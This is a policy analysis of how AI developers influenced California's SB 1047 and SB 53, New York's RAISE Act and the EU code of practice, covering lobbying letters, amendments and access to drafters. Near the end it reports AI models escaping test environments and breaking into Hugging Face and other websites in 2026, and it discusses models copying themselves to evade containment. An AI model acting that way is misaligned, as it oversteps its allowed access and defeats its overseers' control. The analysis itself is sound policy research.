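SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

The 3 July 2024 version of the bill, in the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, required each developer to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing a model and keeping it from causing critical harm. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They also had to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying, and submit the certificates to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

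The attorney general could seek a penalty for any violation, even one that had harmed nobody. For a first violation, the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July, promising to support the bill if legislators made every change it listed. It wanted the state to require safety protocols but not dictate their contents. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. It reported that its own leaders had spent months writing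 such a protocol and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

Anthropic used the same letter to ask for a binding safety duty and for relief from other duties, so the letter is hard to classify as simply for or against regulation.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Both houses passed the amended text two weeks later (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

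The biggest change concerned enforcement before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted to allow this only if a developer had failed to publish or follow a protocol, had made false statements about it, or had created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Legislators instead reserved the large penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In one respect, this limited enforcement more than Anthropic had asked, since a developer that never published a protocol would not have faced those penalties unless harm or an imminent threat resulted.

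But the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction against any violation. On paper, this power was broader than in the July text, which had allowed injunctions only where a model had already done harm or posed an imminent risk. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only to prevent irreparable injury. The bill did not require a catastrophe before the attorney general could seek an injunction, although the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reported that it did.

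Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, and legislators did so. But they moved its main powers to the existing Government Operations Agency and let it issue binding rules for auditors. They also kept the board that would have supervised the division and expanded it from five members to nine, adding experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

The July bill would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The amended bill replaced this with "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases, which depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the developer's place. A developer that took sensible precautions would have had a defence even if those precautions failed. Anthropic had criticised the old test and asked that the quality of a developer's protocol count in judging reasonable care. Legislators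 added that factor and three others.

The table covers Anthropic's other main requests.

| Anthropic's request | Bill as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove penalties for perjury | No mention of perjury | Adopted |
| Remove a duty to charge customers uniform prices | No such duty | Adopted |
| Have developers publish redacted protocols | Publication required | Adopted |
| Exempt anyone who modifies a model for less than $10 million or 10% of its original cost, whichever is greater | Exemption below $10 million | Partly adopted |
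| Stop requiring developers to specify all their tests before training | Test records due before release, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a dangerous model with secure storage | Deletion no longer named, but not ruled out | Partly adopted |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees who report false statements or broken protocols | Broader protection, including for contractors | Rejected |
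| Remove identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Checks kept | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | Rejected |
| Delete a catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Category kept | Rejected |

In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". That is a fair summary, but not every amendment made the bill easier on developers. Legislators moved the start of mandatory outside audits from 2028 to 2026, a change Anthropic had not requested.

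### Who caused the amendments?

Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Calvin gave credit more broadly to industry, academics and open-source developers, without naming a company. He wrote that the pricing rule was dropped because startups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences, and that the division was dropped because people worried about excessive overhead.

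The bill was already changing before Anthropic wrote its letter. In June, a committee proposed removing an exemption and placing the Frontier Model Division under a board, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Some of the August changes might have come without the letter.

Still, Anthropic very likely caused some of the amendments. They came three weeks after its letter and matched it in detail, and the bill's author acknowledged the connection. The $10 million limit for modified models, for example, appears in both the letter and the amended bill. But Calvin presented that limit as a protection for the open-source community, which had its own reasons to want one.

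The amendments did not win over every critic. The week before them, Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix" and worried about its effect on open models. Meta declined to discuss the changes. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute thought they would appease "a couple of leading AI companies" while doing little for universities and open-source developers. His criticism was a little harsh, because the $10 million limit helped anyone who modified open models cheaply. But the limit gave companies like Meta no assurance that they could keep releasing the original models.

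### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day as Anthropic's second letter. It supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but opposed the whole bill, rather than asking for changes to particular clauses. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security for federal agencies, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. OpenAI was willing to see states regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring.

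Anthropic agreed that, in theory, the federal government might be best placed to act, but did not expect Congress to do so in time. It told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

Newsom's veto on 29 September gave OpenAI the result it wanted, but in his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His stated objection, which OpenAI had not raised, was that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them, although smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

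One passage of Newsom's veto message is closer to Anthropic's letter. Anthropic had told him that strategies for reducing risk were "in a state of rapid evolution", and he wrote that strategies for addressing catastrophic harm were "rapidly evolving". Both called for adaptable regulation. If Newsom borrowed the point, he turned a caveat from a company that leaned towards the bill into a reason to veto it, but the idea was common enough that he could have found it elsewhere. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress had also urged him to veto the bill, so OpenAI was one of several possible influences on him.

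### The expert report

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a report on how California should govern AI. A draft came out in March 2025, and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), followed in June. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish information about their models and safety practices and outsiders could check it. The main tools were disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

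The draft received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Industry therefore sent at most half, and the mix was far more even than in the EPA's air pollution rulemakings.

The feedback did not change the report's basic approach, since the March draft had already recommended the same main tools. Bommasani and colleagues gave the responses their own chapter in the final version, with sections on clarifications, substantive criticisms, topics for further inquiry and changes to the text. The chapter is organized by subject rather than by sender, so it is much less useful for tracing a developer's influence than a signed letter with a list of amendments.

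### How SB 53 became narrower

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, after the final report, he added duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents. His office said the bill would write developers' voluntary safety commitments into law so that all developers would compete on equal terms.

Legislators then narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue at which the strictest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered through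 regulation, whistleblower protection for contractors, and the requirement that companies publish assessments of the risks from models they used only internally.

The committee linked specific cuts to the bill's opponents, which is a clearer acknowledgement than most comments receive, but it did not say which opponent had obtained which cut. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, industry critics mostly took their objections to Wiener's office this time rather than airing them in public. They complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

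The most telling change was the removal of audits, which the bill had included until its opponents objected. Bommasani and colleagues had named outside evaluation as a key way to increase transparency. The final text requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any.

Anthropic and OpenAI again took different positions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It still preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one, and it liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

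OpenAI (2025) had written to Newsom in August without endorsing the bill. It asked California to treat a developer as compliant if the developer signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. Legislators adopted a narrower provision, which lets a state office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's rules if the federal document is at least as strict. Signing the European code or a voluntary agreement with CAISI does not qualify.

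The committee's summary names no other frontier developer on either side. Google and Meta belonged to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, but membership doesn't show that either wanted every change the association sought.

The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and his office praised its "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

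Newsom's signing of SB 53 casts some doubt on his stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest duties for companies with high revenue, so it also targets the largest developers. Newsom may have minded this less because SB 53's duties are lighter, or the weight of SB 1047's duties may have been his main objection all along.

### Did Anthropic get in 2025 what it had asked for in 2024?

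SB 53 matches several parts of Anthropic's 2024 letter more closely than the amended SB 1047 did. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they decide what it contains. The state can fine them for breaking these duties or misleading the public, even if no harm has occurred. The law does not require identity checks on cloud customers. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic had asked for the 15-day period a year earlier, without success.

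Anthropic probably deserves some credit for this, since it had proposed the ideas and the 15-day figure to the same senator. But the expert report had also favoured disclosure, and after the veto Wiener had good reason to offer Newsom a less demanding bill.

SB 53 also leaves out what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, shared liability for a catastrophe that a poor protocol helped cause. In August 2024, Anthropic had warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 adds fines, but a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it may break no rule. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which includes the part of its proposal that developers would find easiest to accept.

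### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The bill barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul sought a narrower law after technology companies lobbied against the bill. She signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026. The amended version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It largely followed SB 53, but kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

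The evidence that developers shaped the law is weaker for New York than for California. Companies lobbied, and Governor Hochul then asked for a bill with fewer duties, but there is no letter like Anthropic's to compare with the amendments, so the cuts can't be traced to particular companies. Hochul also had another reason to make the changes, since California had already enacted SB 53 and copying it would spare developers two conflicting sets of rules. The new maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, the same as California's. If Hochul simply copied SB 53, the companies that weakened the California bill also weakened New York's, whether or not they lobbied in Albany.

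Capitol Releases describes New York's law as building on SB 53. It also reports that lawmakers who wrote the state laws have since asked frontier developers to go further, with a jointly negotiated and independently verified agreement on the pace of AI development.

### Did developers weaken the laws or make them workable?

Developers' duties became weaker between SB 1047 and SB 53. The version of SB 1047 that legislators passed would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and required developers to undergo yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. SB 53 does none of these things. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that faces its full set of duties. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have owed up to $100 million for a first violation that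 caused harm or an imminent threat.

California legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53, but Anthropic later asked for something similar in its 2026 federal framework, which called for mandatory outside evaluations with published findings. The SB 53 audits would not have started until 2030, so a lack of time for companies to prepare is unlikely to explain their removal.

But some of Anthropic's 2024 requests seem to have improved the bill without reducing safety. The July text could be read as forbidding outsiders to test a model until the developer had finished its own tests, which would have delayed the checks the bill was meant to encourage. The final text allowed use for "reasonable evaluation". The July text also called for developers to describe their tests in detail before training runs that could last months, when they could not yet know what the model would be able to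 do. A company that wanted to comply would have needed both problems fixed. Anthropic also requested that developers be made to publish their protocols, a change that let the public see documents that would otherwise have gone only to the state.

The argument that concessions made the laws passable is harder to test. It doesn't hold for 2024, when legislators made the concessions and Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. It is more plausible for 2025, because Wiener knew that Newsom would reject a demanding bill and that there might not be a third chance to pass a law. But nobody can show that Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 over audits due to start in 2030 or a $10 million maximum fine. If he would have, the weaker law may still have been better for the public than none, a possibility that Carpenter and Moss's account of capture allows.

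Anthropic argued in 2024 that a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would distract the people responding to it. New York's law will partly test that claim from January 2027, when large developers will have to meet the same deadline there. California generally allows them 15 days. If developers meet New York's deadline without trouble, California's longer one will look more like a concession to them than a fix for a real problem.

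## What did developers' feedback change in the European code of practice?

Developers probably helped remove large-scale discrimination from the code's list of risks that every frontier developer must assess, and soften several copyright rules. Google, Microsoft and a group of unnamed developers also asked for external evaluation of their models to be optional, but they did not get this change. Loss of control stayed on the list, and no developer asked the drafters to remove it in the papers described below.

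### What is the code, and who wrote it?

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and heavier ones on developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The code of practice explains in more detail how to meet these duties until technical standards are ready. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all these developers, while its safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

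Signing the code is voluntary. But a developer that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU releases final code of practice for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the code of practice. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the matter. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about losing control of AI, and Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on California's expert report.

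An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354. Participants could comment on each of the three drafts, usually within a few weeks.

| Version | Published | Comments due | Risks that developers must assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Six listed risks |
| Second draft | December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | A mandatory list that included discrimination, and a weaker second list |
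| Third draft | March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Discrimination moved to the weaker list |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | Four named risks, plus any others the developer finds to be systemic |

The drafters warned in the second draft that they might later drop feedback they had adopted, and that they might not have reached some of the unchanged passages yet. Researchers should therefore be wary of drawing strong conclusions from any single draft.

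Much of the evidence about what developers wanted comes from Germany's public lobbying register. Its entries for Microsoft (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025) and Google (*Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle*, 2025) list papers the companies sent to German ministries and members of parliament. National governments had a say in the code because their representatives sit on the AI Board, which had to approve it along with the Commission. The papers show what the companies wanted at the time, but not necessarily what they told the drafters.

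### The list of risks

Several groups other than the large developers thought the first draft focused too much on extreme risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, complained in its submission (CDT, 2024) that the draft's list of risks favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over known harms to fundamental rights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued in a blog post, *EU AI Act*, that the list almost entirely missed unintentional harms from careless commercial use.

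The second draft split the risks into two tiers. Developers had to assess those in the first tier, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, but only had to consider those in the second. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) write in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that this draft made assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination optional. That seems to be a mistake, because developers who commented on the draft objected that this assessment was still mandatory.

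In February 2025, Google sent a German ministry the confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* on behalf of several unnamed developers. The developers made a request about the code's treatment of discrimination. They argued that discrimination depends mostly on how someone uses a model, so it is hard to measure by testing the model alone. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the anti-lobbying group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that Google and Microsoft had made this request in identical words.

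The third draft made it optional to assess the risk of discrimination. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), legislators who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission vice-president responsible for technology that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention".

The final code partly met them. It names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also analyse whether other risks are systemic, and Torchio and Goodgeri give major accidents and harm to mental health as examples. The final code did not restore discrimination to the list of named risks.

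Developers may have swayed the decision on discrimination, but they weren't the first to raise the issue. According to the joint paper, the chairs had asked in the feedback form whether discrimination belonged on the list.

The developers' argument did not always succeed. In a later submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (April 2025), Microsoft asked the drafters to make harmful manipulation optional too. It used almost the same sentence as the joint paper had used about discrimination, but this time the drafters kept the risk mandatory. They may have considered manipulation more dangerous, or been reluctant to remove another risk after the protests over the first.

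Neither the papers nor the companies' American filings mention loss of control. The omission is more informative in the papers, because the European drafters had proposed a specific duty to assess loss of control, and a developer that strongly objected to it had good reason to say so.

### External evaluation

The drafters also wanted outsiders to check developers' safety tests. In the second draft, this included giving evaluators "grey-box and white-box access", meaning a partial or full view of a model's inner workings. The joint paper called this a "red line" because it could expose trade secrets and make models easier to steal. The developers wanted evaluators to use the kind of interface customers use, and did not want them to publish their results freely.

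The developers also wanted external evaluation to be optional. Google complained to Germany's finance ministry in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that mandatory external evaluations would create bottlenecks and contradict the Act's risk-based approach. Euronews (2025) quotes CCIA, a technology trade association, calling the evaluations "burdensome".

Microsoft made the most detailed case, pointing out that the Act lets developers choose internal or external testing and that few outsiders are qualified to assess these risks. It thought the code should encourage external evaluation before release only if the model posed more risk than models already on the market, the developer lacked the expertise to assess it, and qualified evaluators were available.

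The legal argument is reasonable, since the code was supposed to explain the Act rather than extend it. But a developer that thinks the code is too demanding can refuse to sign and show by other means that it complies with the Act. The shortage of evaluators is a better reason for an exception than for making every evaluation optional.

Critics of the industry worried that the third draft was too vague. In a paper for the Centre for European Policy, *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters warned that the role of external evaluations was still unclear.

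The final code requires external evaluation but allows exceptions. A developer can skip it if the new model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. Two of Microsoft's three conditions appear in the code in some form, but Microsoft wanted evaluation to be voluntary even when its conditions were met.

The first exception may not have been a concession to Microsoft, because the joint paper had already quoted a similar condition, apparently from the second draft. Torchio and Goodgeri expect the exception to matter less than it might seem, because companies want each new model to look different from the last. A developer that advertises a breakthrough will find it harder to argue that the model poses no new risks.

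The European drafters did not give way on this point, while California's legislators dropped the audits from SB 53. The drafters may have found it easier to hold firm because developers could decline to sign the code and no governor had to approve it.

### Incident reporting

Every version of the code included a commitment to report serious incidents, and in their papers, developers asked to narrow it rather than remove it. The joint paper proposed that developers "consider" the AI Office's future reporting templates instead of promising to follow them before they existed. It also suggested requiring developers to investigate only when there was reasonable suspicion that their model was involved.

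Microsoft wanted reports of "near-misses" to be voluntary, because the Act covers only confirmed incidents and staff have limited time. A near miss might be an AI agent that gets out of its test environment but is stopped before it does any damage. Reports of such cases could give regulators an important warning of loss of control by revealing a failed safeguard before it leads to disaster. But a developer can't easily report every near miss until someone defines the term.

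Microsoft got part of what it wanted in the final code. Reporting deadlines depend on the harm, with two days for a first report about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other serious harms. Near misses still appear in the code, but as supporting data in a report on a serious incident they may be connected to.

Torchio and Goodgeri were more concerned about what regulators would learn before an incident. Developers only have to submit a full safety report when they release a model, so the AI Office might discover a dangerous ability too late. They wanted developers to share interim reports earlier.

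### Two other changes to the safety chapter

Developers had more success with adequacy assessments. The third draft would have required developers to send forecasts of a model's abilities and risks to the AI Office within four weeks of first notifying the office about the model. Microsoft objected that training would often still be under way, so the forecasts would be incomplete and misleading. Anthropic had made a similar complaint about testing plans in SB 1047. The drafters removed the assessments from the final code.

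They also removed the code's protections for whistleblowers, according to Torchio and Goodgeri, but neither the joint paper nor Microsoft's paper on the third draft contained such a request. These papers therefore don't show that industry was responsible for every cut to the code.

### Did developers have privileged access?

Model developers met the chairs in workshops that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigated the process with the German group LobbyControl, reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

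About 350 other organisations had to rely on working groups and crowded plenary meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. During meetings they could not speak or write comments, only react with emojis. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

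In January 2025, however, Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. They did heavily outnumber developers, but the number of organisations is a poor guide to how much time each had with the drafters.

The drafters openly listed the workshops in the second draft as a feature of the process, and wrote that they were trying to be as transparent and accessible as possible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. The Commission and the AI Office did not reply to Corporate Europe Observatory before it published its report in April 2025.

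Complaints continued until the end. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion. Torchio and Goodgeri report that experts in the working groups also noticed a loss of transparency from about the time of the third draft. They still thought the Commission had managed most of the process skilfully. The US government also pressed the Commission, in a letter that *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes as pushing back against the code.

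This is good evidence that developers had better access, but weaker evidence that the access changed the code. The clearest signs of influence are in the copyright chapter. The joint paper asked for "reasonable efforts" in place of "best efforts", and Google wanted the same standard for checking datasets. The third draft then replaced a requirement for proper checks on other people's datasets with one to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them. The phrase is common in legal writing, but both papers had asked for a change in this direction.

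Developers could also influence the code by threatening not to sign it. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the code would be "a joke". Such a threat may have given the drafters a reason to make concessions even to arguments they found unconvincing, as the threat of a lawsuit does in American rulemaking. The drafters still did not give way on external evaluation.

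### Research on European consultations

No study has yet traced every request through the drafts of the code. The closest quantitative work on AI, *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024), covers what organisations wanted from the AI Act, before the code existed. It used responses to European public consultations to compare businesses with other groups. All types of organisation had concerns about AI and supported some regulation, but businesses were less worried about AI's harms and preferred looser rules. The gap was wider in countries with more competitive AI industries.

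This fits the dispute over external evaluation, where developers wanted a lighter requirement but did not oppose safety testing in general. The study measured preferences, not results, so it can't show who got what they wanted. Developers also make requests privately, as OpenAI did in its 2022 paper on the AI Act.

Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evidence from 4,325 responses to a consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. Their tool, described in *Traceable by Design*, might help with the next step. Earlier software mostly sorted whole documents by topic, which is less useful for studying influence.

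The tool could show what each sender asked for, but a researcher would still have to match the requests with later drafts. For the code, the researcher would also need to get the responses, because the drafters collected comments through surveys sent to participants rather than through the Commission's public portal, which the Digital Fairness Act consultation used.

### Who signed?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all signed the code. Google had reservations, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. The company thought the final version was better than earlier ones but still feared that copyright rules, slower approvals and exposed trade secrets would hold back AI in Europe. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

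Meta refused to sign the code, Reuters reported in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had already called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained.

Google and Microsoft had also complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, but both signed a code that still required external evaluation. Either their objections were less firm than terms like "red line" implied, or the exceptions and other changes satisfied them. xAI's choice suggests that at least one developer found the safety chapter easier to accept than the other two.

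### How does enforcement stand?

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover Meta even though it refused the code, because the penalties are for breaking the Act.

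The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI had published an account of how it follows the code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

The office may not have enough staff to check such accounts. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, Torchio and Goodgeri put the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute at 250. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

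An incident that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 has already raised doubts about the reporting system. Two of the company's models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". The Commission could not yet impose fines at the time, and OpenAI may not have thought the break-in met the code's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations.

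## Do safety-critical positions get fair weight against industry?

Safety-critical positions usually get a formal hearing and sometimes win, but developers have better access to officials and hold much of the evidence officials want. Whether this is unfair depends on whether fairness means an equal chance to be heard, equal treatment of comments of equal quality, or weight in proportion to how many people are affected and how much is at stake. AI policymaking has sometimes met one of these standards while failing another.

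### Three tests of fair weight

Anyone could send the White House up to 15 pages on its AI Action Plan, so everyone had the same formal chance to be heard. But that chance does little if officials have already decided. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Public Participation in Rulemaking at Federal Agencies* (2020), agencies tend to settle the content of rules before the comment period, at a stage when they can choose whom to listen to. The Niskanen Center reports that the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter found agencies proposing complicated rules on short timetables when they faced pressure from interest groups. This may protect officials from lobbyists, but it probably hurts a small charity more than a company with a policy department.

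Equal treatment is harder to check because it requires two comments that differ only in who sent them. The Action Plan allows a rough comparison, since Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute both asked for compulsory testing, though Anthropic attached a condition. Neither got it. Being a frontier developer did not help Anthropic, so officials seem to have cared more about the request than the sender. But one pair of requests is too little evidence to be sure, and Du found that public companies did better at the SEC than academics with letters of similar quality, which gives some reason for concern.

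Fair weight could mean weighting issues by the number of people affected, judged by how many write in. By that standard, copyright should have dominated the Action Plan, but the plan did not mention it. If issues are weighted by the stakes instead, catastrophic risk has a much stronger claim, because a disaster could kill people who had never heard of the consultation.

How much weight a warning deserves depends on how likely the disaster is. If a disaster would kill ten million people, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year means 10,000 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-ten-million chance means one. Two officials who agree that weight should depend on the expected harm could therefore differ ten-thousandfold on how much a warning deserves if they estimate the probability differently. They would also have to count the harm done by the precautions, such as delaying a model that could have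 helped to develop medicines.

| Process | Equal chance to be heard? | Equal treatment of equal comments? | Weight in proportion to the stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | On paper, since anyone could write | Perhaps; nobody who asked for compulsory testing got it | Disputed; it funds research on control but requires no testing |
| California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | Partly; a safety group sponsored SB 1047, and industry won cuts to both bills | Unknown | Disputed; SB 53 requires disclosure but no audits |
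| European code of practice | No; developers had their own workshops | Unknown | Closer; developers must assess four severe risks and usually get external evaluation |

The European code did worst on access but best on substance, at least for people worried about catastrophic risk. This may be because the drafters included Yoshua Bengio, so safety groups had less need to persuade them that loss of control mattered. An open consultation can be much less useful to safety groups if the officials running it dislike regulation.

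### Why is catastrophic risk hard to argue in a comment?

Agencies favour comments that contain data and precise proposals. The EPA advises commenters to describe their assumptions, supply technical information and "suggest alternatives and substitute language". Former officials seem to want the same, judging by the survey of EPA regulators mentioned earlier (Rachel Topazian, Emma McGinty and Shelley Hearne, 2024). A 2026 review for toxicologists, *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology*, cites the survey as evidence that regulators also find testimony effective. The survey covers one agency and records what regulators think persuaded them, which may differ from what actually did.

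A toxicologist can meet this standard by exposing cells or animals to several doses of a chemical and recording when damage appears. Even then, regulators are selective. The same review describes an assessment of one phthalate, a type of industrial chemical, that began with 1,184 possibly relevant papers and kept 19.

Researchers cannot measure the risk of an AI catastrophe directly. The nearest substitutes are tests of whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, or whether it disobeys instructions in a simulation. Officials have to judge whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. Developers can run the most informative tests because they have the unreleased models and the internal records of what went wrong. A safety group may therefore have to rely on evidence from the company it wants the government to regulate.

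Suppose an agency proposes to make developers report serious incidents within 24 hours. A developer replies that this would take six engineers away from fixing the problem, and attaches staffing records from its last three incidents. A safety group replies that a longer deadline could give a model time to copy itself to other computers. The developer can document the burden, while the group is describing something that may never have happened. An official with no bias towards industry could reasonably find the developer's comment better supported, even though the harm that worries the group is far larger. Holding both comments to the same standard of evidence would then give the safety position less weight than the stakes might warrant.

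Supporters of incident reporting or outside audits can now make their case somewhat more easily, because they can cite the AI agents that broke into outside websites during tests in 2026. But the break-ins were far from catastrophic, and officials may still doubt that they are much evidence of a risk of mass casualties.

### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Many people who oppose new AI laws say governments should wait for evidence of harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect several versions of this argument before disputing it. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Newsom there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI aren't meaningful because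 there is no past data to check them against. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposes new kinds of regulation until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

There is a good case for waiting for evidence before regulating. A rule based on a guess may require the wrong precaution, and developers and regulators will then spend time on it that they could have spent on a real danger. Anthropic made a version of this argument about SB 1047. Requiring evidence also stops officials from giving the most weight to whoever describes the most frightening scenario.

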